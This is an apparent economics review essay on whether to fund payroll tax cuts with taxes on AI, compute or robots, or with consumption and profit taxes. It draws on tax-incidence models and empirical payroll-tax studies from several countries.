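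Albrecht concludes that a capital tax hurts workers more as AI gets better at replacing them. This conclusion depends on how readily savers supply capital. For a small tax, the pass-through formula gives workers' share of the burden as e_S / (e_S + e_D), where e_S is the elasticity of capital supply and e_D is the elasticity of capital demand. e_D equals σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, divided by labour's share of income.

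| Response of capital supply (e_S) | Workers' share if σ = 0.5 | Workers' share if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.65, the value used by Acemoglu and colleagues | 44% | 21% |
| 10, within Zwick's range of 6 to 14 | 92% | 80% |
| Unlimited, as in Albrecht's model | 100% | 100% |

When capital can replace workers more easily, workers bear a smaller share of a small tax on it, unless the supply of capital is unlimited. Firms that can easily do without extra capital are less willing to pay more for it, so its owners absorb more of the tax. The argument therefore depends more on how strongly savers respond to the tax than on how well AI replaces people.

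An international agreement could stop companies from moving their data centres to avoid the tax, but Albrecht points out that it could not make people save. The effect he describes would also take time. The owner of an existing data centre can do little to avoid a new tax, and so bears much of the cost at first. That period might be short for AI. Albrecht considers it plausible that advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, which would leave about half after two years.

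Whether a company can avoid the tax by moving work abroad also depends on the type of tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats compute and robot taxes separately from token taxes. A company can avoid a national compute tax by training its models in Canada or the Gulf, as Albrecht expects. Moving abroad would not avoid a token tax on domestic customers, because that tax would apply wherever the data centre was.

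The Tax Foundation applies the argument to investment more broadly. Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that taxing automation would slow productivity growth and leave workers with lower wages and fewer jobs in the long run. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, compares AI taxes to a hypothetical nineteenth-century tax meant to slow the railways. These arguments require only that workers become more productive when firms invest, which is a separate question from the measured effects of machines on wages.

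### What a revenue-neutral swap does to real wages

Economists had a similar debate in the 1990s about taxing pollution and using the money to cut taxes on work. Supporters hoped for a "double dividend" of a cleaner environment and a less harmful tax system. Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, showed why the second benefit might not appear. In their model, labour is the only input and workers are the only consumers. They choose how much to work and how to split their spending between clean and polluting goods.

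The same reasoning applies if AI-made services replace the polluting goods. Let A be the quantity of these services that workers buy, t_A the tax on each unit, W workers' earnings before tax and t_L the tax rate on those earnings. A small change, written Δ, in the two tax rates changes workers' purchasing power by

−W·Δt_L − A·Δt_A.

The first term is the gain from a lower tax on earnings, and the second is the cost of higher prices. For the government to collect the same total as before, the changes in revenue must add up to zero:

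A·Δt_A + t_A·ΔA + W·Δt_L + t_L·ΔW = 0.

Putting the two together gives

change in workers' purchasing power = t_A·ΔA + t_L·ΔW.

If there is initially no AI tax, t_A is zero and the first term disappears. The payroll tax cut exactly offsets the higher prices, leaving workers' purchasing power per hour unchanged. They therefore have no reason to work more or less, and the second term is also zero.

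Raising an existing AI tax to fund a payroll tax cut leaves workers worse off. Suppose a worker buys 20 units of AI-made services at $1 each before tax, and the government raises the tax from 10 to 11 cents a unit. If the worker still bought 20 units, this would collect another 20 cents. But the worker buys 0.2 fewer units, which costs the government about 2 cents, so it can cut the payroll tax by only about 18 cents, and the worker loses about 2 cents overall. The lower real wage may also lead people to work less, which would reduce payroll tax revenue and leave even less money for the cut.

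The AI tax does worse than a payroll tax because its base is narrower. People can avoid the AI tax by buying something else, and the easier it is to switch, the more revenue the government loses. A payroll tax applies to their wages whatever they buy.

The formula for workers' gain gives the same result. With both taxes fully passed on, it was φ(1 − s) − ω, which is zero if workers make all the purchases (s = 1) and investment is not reduced (ω = 0). The share of the payroll tax cut that reaches wages does not matter, because workers get the rest through lower prices. The formula does not include the revenue lost when people buy less AI. Subtracting that revenue leaves workers with a loss of 10 cents per dollar in the example.

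*Environmental taxes and labor-market distortions* (Bovenberg and de Mooij, 1994) contains the pollution model that most resembles a tax on business AI. In its small country, firms use labour, capital and a polluting input such as energy. Capital can move abroad but workers cannot, and world markets set the prices of goods. Taxing the input therefore cannot raise prices or reduce investors' returns, so wages before tax fall. Using the revenue to cut the tax on labour restores take-home pay at first. But as firms use less of the input, revenue shrinks and take-home pay falls below its starting level.

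Michel presents higher prices and lower wages as separate objections, but workers cannot bear the same dollar of tax twice. If firms sell at fixed world prices, they cannot pass the tax on to customers (ρA = 0), so all of it comes out of wages (ω = 1). If they can raise prices at home, customers can end up paying all of it (ρA = 1), with none coming out of wages (ω = 0). Workers may do better in the second case, because retired people and investors also pay the higher prices.

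Bovenberg and de Mooij show that the harm payroll taxes do, which supporters of a swap often emphasise, can weaken the case for replacing them. If the new tax also lowers real wages, it adds to the same harm, and the damage is greatest where taxes on work are already high. A pollution tax may still be worthwhile because it makes the air cleaner. An AI tax would need a comparable benefit, such as preventing the lost sales in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Albrecht suggests that AI may instead bring benefits its users do not pay for, as developers learn from one another, though he distrusts such arguments on either side.

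### Conditions under which workers can still gain

In *Environmental taxation and employment*, Bovenberg (1995) argues that a tax swap can reduce the burden on workers only if it doesn't raise the overall tax burden by much and shifts part of the burden to people who live on capital, natural resources or public benefits.

An AI tax that raises prices does shift some of the burden off workers, because many consumers do not work. With both taxes fully passed on, the earlier gain was 24 cents per dollar. That gain falls to about 16 cents if the government loses 10 cents of each dollar as people buy less AI, and disappears if it loses about 29 cents. If AI purchases fall by 1.1% for each 1% rise in price, as in the earlier example, the gain disappears at a tax rate of about 35%. If they fall by 3%, it disappears just above 10%. Both figures assume that people work the same hours.

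Some of the consumers who do not work have lost their jobs to AI. Bovenberg and de Mooij warn that moving the burden to people on benefits can make the tax system more efficient but incomes less equal. American Social Security pensions rise with consumer prices, so retired people would get some of the money back, but this would add to the costs of the programme that payroll taxes fund.

Economic rents could also change the result. *Ricardian rents, environmental policy and the ‘double-dividend’ hypothesis* (Bento and Jacobsen, 2007) adds an input in fixed supply to the tax-swap model. The owner of such an input earns a rent and cannot respond to a tax by supplying less, so some of the burden can stay with the owner. A data centre site with a scarce grid connection might earn such a rent, and a company with an AI model that rivals cannot match could also earn unusually high profits. Korinek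 and Lockwood (2026) explain that taxing rents does not discourage the activity that earns them, while taxing the return needed to make an investment worthwhile does. A token tax applies to both, and it reduces the rent only if the seller cannot pass the full tax on to buyers through higher prices.

Workers can also gain if the tax system already favours machines. If AI receives a net subsidy, t_A is negative in the equation for purchasing power. Reducing the subsidy leads people to use less AI, so ΔA is also negative and the product of the two is positive. This gain is the money the government saves by no longer subsidising AI use that made sense only because of the subsidy.

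The critics accept part of this. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, would end energy credits, grants for chip factories and state tax breaks that benefit AI. He would also cut payroll taxes, but would fund the cut by reducing public spending. Albrecht, in his essay on compute taxes, agrees with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the American tax code penalises labour relative to machines, and would correct that before creating a new tax.

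The model assumes that everyone who wants to work at the going wage can find a job. Koskela, Schöb and Sinn (1998) answer Bovenberg and de Mooij without that assumption, by considering economies where high labour taxes and generous benefits push up wages and keep people out of work. If a payroll tax cut leads firms to hire some of the unemployed, earnings rise, t_L·ΔW becomes positive, and the extra revenue can pay for part of the cut. Koskela and Schöb later extended the case to taxes on mobile capital.

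The benefit depends on labour becoming cheaper for employers. If workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices, employers save less and hire fewer people than they otherwise would. Bovenberg and de Mooij expect a swap to be more costly if real wages cannot fall. American unemployment was 4.4% when Muresianu wrote, which left limited room for employment gains. There would be more room if AI put many people out of work and a lower payroll tax made it worthwhile for employers to offer other jobs those people could do.

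## A third view: tax consumption or profits instead of machines

Some economists want governments to rely less on taxes on work but think it would be wrong to tax machines instead. They would tax consumption, or the profits of companies and the income of their owners. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* is the most developed version of this view, and it divides the effect of AI on tax revenue into two stages.

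In the first stage, AI does more of the work but people still do almost all the consuming. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, which limits what a government can raise by taxing them. If λ is labour's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1% more of their pay, the limit is

maximum labour tax revenue / output = λ / (1 + ελ).

With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, 26% when they receive 30%, and less than 10% when they receive 10%. All American taxes now total about 25% of output. AI could increase output so much that wage taxes raised more dollars than before, but that revenue would be a shrinking share of output. Consumption taxes would not have this problem, because people would still spend their income, whatever its source.

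In the second stage, which is hypothetical, AI systems would also use up much of what they produce, for instance by building more data centres and power plants. Little of this output would reach people as wages or purchases, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

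### Taxing AI only when consumers buy it

In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes and taxes on services performed by robots, if only final users owe them. They reject compute taxes and taxes on owning robots as a main source of revenue, because those taxes discourage investment. In a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

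A value-added tax, or VAT, can separate household use of AI from business use. Businesses reclaim the VAT on what they buy, so only the final customer bears it. At 10%, a household with a $20 chatbot subscription would pay $22. A software company that bought $100 worth of tokens would reclaim the tax on them, and its customers would pay $15 in VAT on a product priced at $150. They would pay the same $15 if the company had used people instead of AI. The tax does not build up from stage to stage, and it gives the company no reason to change how it makes its product.

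This is also why a VAT could favour workers over AI only through the payroll tax cut it funded.

A general VAT would already cover chatbots used by households, so adding a token tax would single them out. For today's economy, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing most consumer goods at the same rate. They see more reason to vary rates once labour matters less, and digital services might then be taxed at a higher rate because they are easier to monitor than goods sold on the black market. Until then, their argument is a better case for a broad consumption tax that includes AI than for a special tax on AI.

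### What workers pay as buyers

Consumption taxes are designed to fall on consumers. A consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ / (1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time tax at that same rate on existing wealth. For example, a 25% consumption tax is like a 20% tax on both. Someone who earns $100 and has no savings can buy $80 worth of goods under either a 20% payroll tax or a 25% consumption tax.

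Workers gain from a switch to a consumption tax only because other people pay it too, as with an AI tax passed on in higher prices. Suppose workers earn $60, people living on wealth and profits have $40 to spend, and a 20% payroll tax raises $12. A consumption tax could raise the same $12 by taking 12% of everyone's spending, which is the same as adding 13.6% to prices. If workers received the whole payroll tax cut, they could buy $52.80 worth of goods instead of $48. They would gain 40 cents for each dollar of payroll tax removed, and people living on wealth and profits would lose the same amount.

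Germany has used higher VAT to help pay for lower payroll taxes, but the United States has no national VAT to raise. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

Consumption taxes are often regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with that amount. In their formal model, the revenue pays for equal transfers to everyone. These transfers would help people who had lost their jobs to AI, whom a payroll tax cut would not help. Korinek and Lockwood would make support conditional on work only if work had benefits that people overlooked, such as the structure it gives daily life, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

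### Why a tax on rent should leave prices alone

Economic rent is profit beyond what makes an investment worthwhile. Suppose only one company offers AI contract reviews, and each review costs it $2. It can sell 80 reviews at $10 and earn $640, or 70 at $11 and earn $630, so it charges $10. The government could introduce one of two taxes:

- **25% profit tax:** the company keeps 0.75 × $640 = $480 at a price of $10, or 0.75 × $630 = $472.50 at $11.
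- **$2 tax per review:** the company keeps 80 × $6 = $480 at a price of $10, or 70 × $7 = $490 at $11.

Under the profit tax, the company keeps its price at $10 and the government collects $160. Under the tax on each review, the company raises its price to $11 and the government collects $140. In the formula for workers' gain, ρA and ω are both zero under a pure tax on rent, so workers would keep the full 84 cents per dollar in the earlier example. For the same reason, a profit tax does not slow automation, which supporters of an automation tax consider a drawback.

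The example leaves out what the company spent to develop its AI model. If the government taxes the money needed to recover that cost, the company may not develop the next one. A cash-flow tax avoids this by letting companies deduct investment in full immediately, but not interest. Suppose investors need a 5% return, and a company spends $1 billion and receives $1.5 billion a year later. At a tax rate of 25%, the deduction is worth $250 million when the company invests, and the government collects $375 million a year later. After allowing for the 5% return, the government has taken $112.5 million, a quarter of the $450 million in rent.

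### Why AI rents are hard to measure

The deduction is worth $250 million immediately only if the company has other profits to deduct it from, or if the government pays it the difference. At a 25% rate, the government would owe $5 billion to an AI developer that earned $10 billion and spent $30 billion on chips and training. If the government instead made the company save its unused deductions for later years without interest, the tax would fall partly on the normal return and could discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. Gordon and Patel warn that substantial revenue from a windfall tax may be years away, which is a serious problem for a swap meant to pay for a payroll tax cut now.

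Risk makes rent harder to identify. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in AI, nine lose everything and one receives $10.5 billion. The winner appears to have made a windfall, but investors as a group earned only 5%. A tax on the winner that gave the losers nothing back would make the investments unattractive as a group. Much of what an established AI company earns may likewise be a return on earlier research. Korinek and Lockwood suggest windfall taxes that apply only above a specified rate of return, but the government would still have to decide how much of a high return was a reward for risk.

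Some rents may be easier to identify, such as those from land, radio spectrum and datasets that no one can copy. A chipmaker with little competition may also earn rent, and taxing that profit is different from taxing every company that owns its chips. Korinek and Lockwood find that when a government cannot separate rent from the normal return and has only limited consumption taxes, the presence of rent justifies taxing the two together at a higher rate.

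Companies can also report their profits in another country. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a profit tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies, built on the existing plan for a global minimum tax. The tax would depend on countries coordinating. Alternatively, a sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies, which would give the public part of the profits without measuring rent.

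### Taxing capital income more broadly

Gordon and Patel doubt that a tax on AI can both slow its adoption and raise much money, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. They would instead tax capital income more heavily, since most of the gains from AI are likely to be capital income. Their options include raising rates on corporate profits and capital gains, introducing a wealth tax, and ending the rule that exempts heirs from tax on gains made before they inherited.

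Gordon and Patel base part of this case on the scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Federal debt is on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In the scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The reduction is largest when AI displaces workers and the gains go to people at the top. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below its current share of GDP. But Gordon and Patel are mainly concerned with the debt, and money used to reduce it could not also pay for a payroll tax cut.

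The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) also lists stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among the possible responses to AI. This conflicts with part of Korinek and Lockwood's argument, because a broad tax on capital income falls on normal returns as well as rents. In their model, the government could abolish that tax, raise the consumption tax and make everyone better off. They would accept a capital income tax in a supporting role if evasion or administrative costs limited the consumption tax. Albrecht's objection that people will save less and wages will fall also applies to a capital income tax. The objection is weaker for gains that shareholders have already made, because taxing those gains cannot undo past investment, though it may affect what investors expect in future.

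### A model in which the best robot tax is zero

Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, compare four taxes in a model of the American economy with skilled workers, unskilled workers and a small group of capital owners. In the model, robots and AI compete with unskilled workers and become 50% more productive. Nakatani and Miyamoto then change one tax rate at a time and balance the budget by adjusting payments to unskilled workers, which cannot fall below zero.

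The best robot tax is zero, because the long-run harm from lower investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. Social welfare, measured as the average percentage gain across the population, rises most when the government cuts the consumption tax from 5.3% to 3.8%. Cutting the tax on unskilled wages from 18.4% to 12.2% raises it by less.

Unskilled workers lose from both cuts. The consumption tax cut lowers their welfare by 1.58%, because it uses up the money for payments to them. The wage tax cut lowers it by 0.58%, as they work longer hours, which pushes down their wages relative to those of skilled workers. A payroll tax cut for low-paid workers can therefore fail to help them if it reduces other support. These experiments do not test a revenue-neutral swap, but Nakatani and Miyamoto also tried changing two tax rates together and found no combination that benefited all three groups.

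The results for the consumption tax depend on how easily machines can replace unskilled workers. The table gives the best rate at different elasticities of substitution between the two.

| Elasticity of substitution | Best consumption tax | Change in unskilled workers' welfare |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.9 (baseline) | 3.8% | −1.58% |
| 2.5 | 3.6% | −2.49% |
| 5 | 44.5% | +76.38% |
| 10 | 59.3% | +116.39% |

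As the elasticity rises from 2.5 to 5, the best policy changes from a tax cut to a very large tax increase, with the revenue going to unskilled workers. At an elasticity of 5, skilled workers lose 57.5% of their welfare. The best robot tax remains zero throughout.

Nakatani and Miyamoto compare only long-run outcomes, so they cannot rule out a temporary robot tax like the one Rebelo and colleagues recommend for the first few decades. They also find that the best capital income tax is zero, but only because they start from a rate of 2.2%, far below the tax on wages. If they assume equal starting rates, the best capital tax is positive. The revised *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that a small capital income tax is best, while keeping the baseline robot tax at zero.

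### Making labour taxes more progressive

A government could also keep taxing work but shift more of the burden to high earners. An early version of the study by Rebelo and colleagues finds that combining a more progressive American income tax with a robot tax would reduce inequality, but at a substantial cost to the economy. A redesigned income tax could reduce inequality at a smaller cost. *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) analyzes the choice of taxes with a task-based model, the type Acemoglu and colleagues use.

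Progressive taxes help less when employers have power over wages. If workers keep less of a raise, they have less reason to move to a firm that pays more, which lets employers hold wages down. Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Power with Worker and Firm Heterogeneity*, find that effects of this kind reduce the optimal progressivity of taxes by a third and the resulting welfare gain by two-thirds.

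### The reply from supporters of an automation tax

Critics of AI taxes can accept much of the case for taxing consumption. Muresianu favours a shift towards it however AI develops, along with changes to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. Supporters of an automation tax have more reason to object, because they want to change firms' decisions as well as raise money. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income, which a consumption tax might fund, does not change those decisions, and giving workers shares in their companies does not necessarily stop firms from automating too much.

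Korinek and Lockwood allow one exception to their rule against taxing machines. Research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz shows that when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile because it encourages developers to invent tools that make workers more productive. Robot, compute and token taxes could all have this effect. A tax meant to steer technology works only while labour is still valuable, so it would have to come early. By contrast, Korinek and Lockwood would wait until the second stage to rely on taxing AI capital for revenue.

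## How much of a payroll tax cut reaches wages

Michel expects a payroll tax cut to raise workers' pay, while Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to make people cheaper to employ. A cut can do some of each. A share φ of the cut reaches take-home pay, and the rest lowers the cost of employing people.

### Why economists expect workers to get the money

The usual view is that workers bear payroll taxes, because employers respond to the cost of labour more strongly than people respond to pay. Employers who find labour cheaper want more of it, and they bid up wages until most of the saving is gone. Workers are the sellers of labour, so in a competitive market the earlier pass-through formula gives their share of a small cut as

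φ = e_D / (e_D + e_S),

where e_D is employers' elasticity of demand for labour and e_S is workers' elasticity of supply. If e_D is 2 and e_S is 0.5, workers receive 80% of the cut.

A minimum wage can prevent any of a payroll tax cut from reaching wages. Suppose the minimum is $15 an hour and the employer owes another 7.65% in payroll tax, so an hour of work costs the employer about $16.15. A firm will not hire someone whose work brings in $15.50 an hour. Without the employer's tax, the firm can hire that person at $15, and it has no need to offer more while other people want the same job. The cut then creates a job but does not raise pay for people already working at the minimum.

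Employers may also avoid setting different pay for colleagues when only the tax on them differs. A tax rise reaches wages slowly, through smaller raises, because firms rarely cut pay in cash terms. After a tax cut, an employer can wait to raise pay until the next pay round, or until competitors start offering more.

The link between contributions and benefits matters as well. If paying more into a scheme earns a worker a larger pension, the worker may regard the contribution as part of their pay. Bozio, Breda and Grenet (2019), in *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Social Security Contributions?*, include this in the formula through q, the value workers place on a dollar of contributions:

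share that falls on workers = (e_D + q·e_S) / (e_D + e_S).

If workers value each dollar fully, q is 1 and they bear the whole contribution, whatever the elasticities. A swap would change only how benefits are funded. Workers would lose no benefits when their contributions fell, so q would be 0 for the cut.

### Contributions that buy benefits

The best-known evidence that workers get the whole cut comes from Chile, which privatised its public pensions. *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (Gruber 1997) studies a census of manufacturing firms whose average payroll tax rate fell from 30% to 5% in six years. Wages rose by the full amount of the cut, and employment did not change. Gruber estimated tax rates from each firm's tax payments and average wages, so errors in recorded wages could create a false link between low taxes and high pay. Several methods of dealing with this gave the same result.

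Chile is nevertheless a poor guide to replacing payroll taxes with a tax on robots or AI. As Bozio and colleagues point out, Chilean workers had to save for private pensions in place of the public ones they lost. Part of their raise therefore paid for pensions that the old tax had provided.

France offers a closer test, because some of its contributions earn benefits for the worker and others do not. Bozio and colleagues studied three increases in employer contributions on pay above a ceiling, set at around the 70th percentile of earnings. They compared full-time workers earning up to 40% above the ceiling with those earning just below it, and followed both groups for several years.

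| Purpose of the contribution | Employer rate above the ceiling | Higher benefits for the worker? | Share that fell on wages |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Supplementary pensions, 1999–2005 | 4.5% to 12% | Yes | 106% |
| Family benefits, 1989–1990 | 0% to 7% | No | 6% |
| Health care, 1981–1984 | 4.5% to 12.6% | No | 21% |

The results for family benefits and health care are not statistically different from zero. If the calculation does not allow each worker's pay to follow its own trend, they rise to 21% and 38% respectively, and the pension result falls to 91%. The gap between pensions and the other contributions is large either way.

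Ordinary differences in supply and demand cannot easily explain that gap. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.5, the low figures imply elasticities of substitution of 0.03 and 0.13, which would mean that employers could hardly replace workers above the ceiling with workers just below it. French estimates for workers with and without a university education, who differ much more, run from 2 to almost 4.

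But unions and employers negotiated the pension reform themselves, while the government imposed the other two increases. Unions may have accepted slower wage growth as part of the deal, which would also explain why pay adjusted so fully.

Bozio and colleagues then compared 21 estimates from several countries. On average, 103% of contributions fell on wages where the link to benefits was strong, and 15% where it was weak or absent. In Colombia, Kugler and Kugler's *Labor Market Effects of Payroll Taxes in Developing Countries* found that a 10% rise in payroll taxes lowered factory wages by only 1.4 to 2.3%, while formal employment fell by 4 to 5%. They suspected that wages fell so little because contributions were weakly linked to benefits and employers had difficulty cutting pay.

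*Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?*, the published French study by Bozio, Breda and colleagues, covers six reforms and also examines income taxes. Employees bore nearly all of the income taxes they were liable for, while employers bore most of the contributions that brought workers no benefits in return. At least for individual workers over several years, this contradicts the textbook claim that who bears a tax doesn't depend on who is legally liable for it.

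### Taxes on some workers but not others

A similar result comes from Greece, where people who started work in 1993 or later face a permanently higher ceiling on the earnings subject to payroll tax. *Earnings Determination and Taxes*, by Saez, Matsaganis and Tsakloglou, compared people who started just before and just after the change. In the textbook model, the two groups should cost their employers the same, so the newer workers should be paid less. According to Benzarti's (2024) review, *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, employers instead paid their own half of the extra tax and left workers to pay theirs. Both groups had similar salaries on paper, the figures colleagues are most likely to compare.

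Sweden cut the employer's payroll tax for young workers from 31% to 15%. The cost of employing a young worker with a monthly salary of 20,000 kronor fell from 26,200 to 23,000 kronor. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found that young workers' pay did not rise compared with that of slightly older workers, and their working paper reports the same result after six years. Youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer young people left or lost their jobs.

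Some of the money did reach wages. Firms with many young employees saved the most, and they raised pay for workers of all ages. They also hired more people, bought more equipment and made higher profits. Comparing a 25-year-old with a 27-year-old in the same firm does not show the raise, because both got it. The φ in the formula for a swap should include these shared raises, so it must be higher than the zero in the comparison by age.

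When Sweden later reversed its payroll tax cut for young workers, few of them lost their jobs. One explanation Benzarti reports is that employers had formed a better opinion of young workers while they were cheaper to employ. A payroll tax cut funded by AI revenue could therefore help some groups even if that revenue later ran out, though the evidence comes from one country and one age group.

### Taxes on some firms but not others

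In Finland, firms owed a higher employer payroll tax rate on all their staff if their depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment, exceeded a threshold. Youssef Benzarti and Jarkko Harju compared firms above and below that threshold. According to Benzarti's review, firms bore most of the extra tax. Workers' earnings barely changed, but firms employed fewer people and replaced some low-skilled workers with high-skilled ones. Unequal taxes among colleagues cannot explain these results, because the higher rate applied to all of a firm's staff.

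The Finnish firms with higher payroll taxes also invested less, the opposite of what we would expect if such taxes drove firms towards machines. The unusual rule may be part of the reason, since buying equipment raises depreciation and can push a firm over the threshold. Higher labour costs may also lead firms to shrink and therefore invest less.

American evidence comes mainly from unemployment insurance taxes, because federal payroll tax rates apply to nearly all employers and seldom change. States charge employers more if their former workers have claimed more benefits. After the 2008–2009 recession, several states raised the highest rates or taxed more of each worker's pay. Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, compared employers with a history of layoffs in nine of these states with similar employers in eight states that made little change. The maximum tax rose by an average of $378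 per worker.

Earnings hardly changed, but employment growth fell by 0.43 percentage points over the year for every $100 of extra tax per worker. At that rate, a $378 increase would reduce it by about 1.6 points. Employers hired less but did not dismiss more people, which fits the design of the tax. In 2009 the typical state taxed only the first $10,000 of pay, which most workers earn early in the year, so dismissing someone later saved no tax, while each new hire added to the bill. The effects were strongest for workers under 25 and low-paid workers.

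Guo's result probably understates how much wages would respond to a national tax. A firm that alone faces a higher tax cannot easily pay less than its rivals, because its workers can leave. If every firm faces the same increase, workers cannot avoid the pay cut by changing employers. Research by Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer, which Guo cites, supports this. It found that unemployment insurance taxes were passed on to workers through lower wages when the taxes varied by industry, but not when they varied by employer.

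A national payroll tax cut would apply to nearly every firm and worker, so pay norms and competition with untaxed rivals would not limit wage gains as much as in these studies. The French researchers raise the same caveat in a passage reprinted by TaxProf Blog, saying that employer contributions that seem not to affect individual pay may still lower wages across a firm or a whole market.

Payroll taxes are about 40% in France and 14% in the United States, yet Benzarti points out that labour's share of national income is similar in the two countries. If employers bore these taxes permanently, labour's share should be larger in France. One explanation is that wages adjust across the whole economy in ways that comparisons between firms cannot detect. The similar shares don't prove this, though, because employers could bear the tax on each worker and still keep labour's share steady by employing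 fewer people.

### Britain's payroll tax rise of 2025

In April 2025 Britain raised the payroll tax on nearly all sizeable employers at once. The rate of employer National Insurance contributions rose from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on annual pay above £5,000 instead of £9,100. A larger allowance protected many small firms. Before any allowance, the tax rose by about £870 on a £30,000 salary, or 2.9% of pay, and by about £630 on a part-time job paying £10,000, or 6.3% of pay.

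In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2024), Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumed that employers would absorb 40% of the cost through lower profits in the first year and pass the rest on to workers and consumers. From the second year, it assumed that 24% would come out of profits and 76% out of real wages, with lower pay covering about 61% of the total cost and higher prices about 15%.

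Pay would adjust gradually. Lower wages reduce revenue half as much in the first year as in the second, which implies that pay would absorb only about 30% of the cost at first.

If a payroll tax cut worked the same way in reverse, φ would eventually be 0.61. Workers would gain 61 cents in pay per dollar of tax cut and another 9 cents from lower prices, assuming they make 60% of all purchases. If AI sellers passed on their whole tax, workers would lose 60 cents through higher prices, leaving them a net gain of about 10 cents.

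The OBR also expected the rise to reduce the supply of labour by the equivalent of just over 50,000 people working average hours, half through lost jobs and half through shorter hours. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research group, expected large employers of low-paid staff to suffer most and warned of fewer minimum-wage jobs, according to the BBC's *Workers warned Budget tax rises will hit their wages*. Employers cannot offset the tax by cutting these workers' pay below the legal minimum.

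The shares in the OBR's forecast are assumptions based on elasticities of labour supply and demand, published five months before the tax rose, so they cannot show what happened to British pay. They also fit poorly with the evidence from France. Bozio and colleagues found that employers mostly bore contributions with little connection to individual benefits, and they describe British contributions as having very little connection. The OBR's higher figure is still plausible, because the British rise was far broader than most of the changes economists have studied.

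The OBR treated recent cuts to employees' contributions differently. Its *Monitoring and evaluating the supply side effects of policy measures* estimates that the March 2024 cut would increase labour supply by the equivalent of 98,000 people. The figure would be 74,000 if only 76% of the money reached workers, so the 98,000 estimate assumes that they receive all of it.

By 2029–30, lower wages would reduce the revenue from the British tax rise by £7.5 billion a year, or 29% of what it would otherwise raise, because the government taxes wages. A payroll tax cut that raised wages would likewise recover some of its cost through taxes on the higher wages. Workers would keep less than the full raise, but the government could use the extra revenue for a larger cut.

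### Higher pay or cheaper hiring

Each dollar cut from an employer's payroll tax can either raise a worker's pay or lower the cost of employing that worker, but not both. Suppose the government abolishes the employer's $4,590 tax on the $60,000 salary from the earlier example, and a machine could do the same job for $62,000 a year. The table ignores the tax the worker would owe on a raise.

| φ | Worker's raise | Cost of employing the worker | Cheaper choice |
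|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | $4,590 | $64,590 | Machine |
| 0.6 | $2,754 | $62,754 | Machine |
| 0.3 | $1,377 | $61,377 | Worker |
| 0 | $0 | $60,000 | Worker |

When φ is 1, the payroll tax cut does nothing to save the job. An AI tax could still save it, but only by making the machine more expensive. When φ is 0, the worker keeps the job but gets no raise.

Michel's claim that a payroll tax cut would hardly slow automation depends on φ being close to 1, which is also the value at which workers gain most from a swap. At φ = 1, they would gain $1 in pay for each dollar swapped and, using the earlier example, lose at most 60 cents to higher AI prices, so they would be at least 40 cents better off. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that the cut would not make hiring cheaper and that employers would keep it.

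Supporters face the opposite difficulty, because the more hiring they expect, the less they can promise people who already have jobs. If φ is 0 and the AI tax is fully passed on, those workers would lose out unless employers cut their own prices by the full amount. The gains would go to people who found or kept a job because labour became cheaper. Those gains can be large, since a new job brings a whole wage, but the formula for workers' gain does not count them.

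Guo cites research by Biró and colleagues in which less productive firms responded to payroll taxes by changing employment, while more productive firms passed tax cuts on to workers as higher wages. A payroll tax cut may therefore help low-paid workers mostly through jobs and better-paid workers mostly through raises.

A government can also influence the outcome by choosing which half of the tax to cut. Only a cut in the employer's half makes hiring cheaper at first, and evidence from Greece and France suggests this difference can last for years.

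### A range for φ

For a cut in the employer's half, a reasonable range for the share that reaches wages in the first year or two is 0 to 0.3. The low end reflects the studies from Sweden, Finland and the United States, and the high end reflects the OBR's path for wages in the first year. After several years, the range is wider, from 0.15 to 0.6. The low end is the average where contributions have little or no link to benefits, and the high end is the OBR's long-run assumption. The share could be higher in a fully competitive market.

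Workers get nearly all of a cut in their half of the tax at first, so φ is close to 1. It could fall later if employers offered smaller raises, but employees in Greece and France continued to bear nearly all of the taxes they were liable for.

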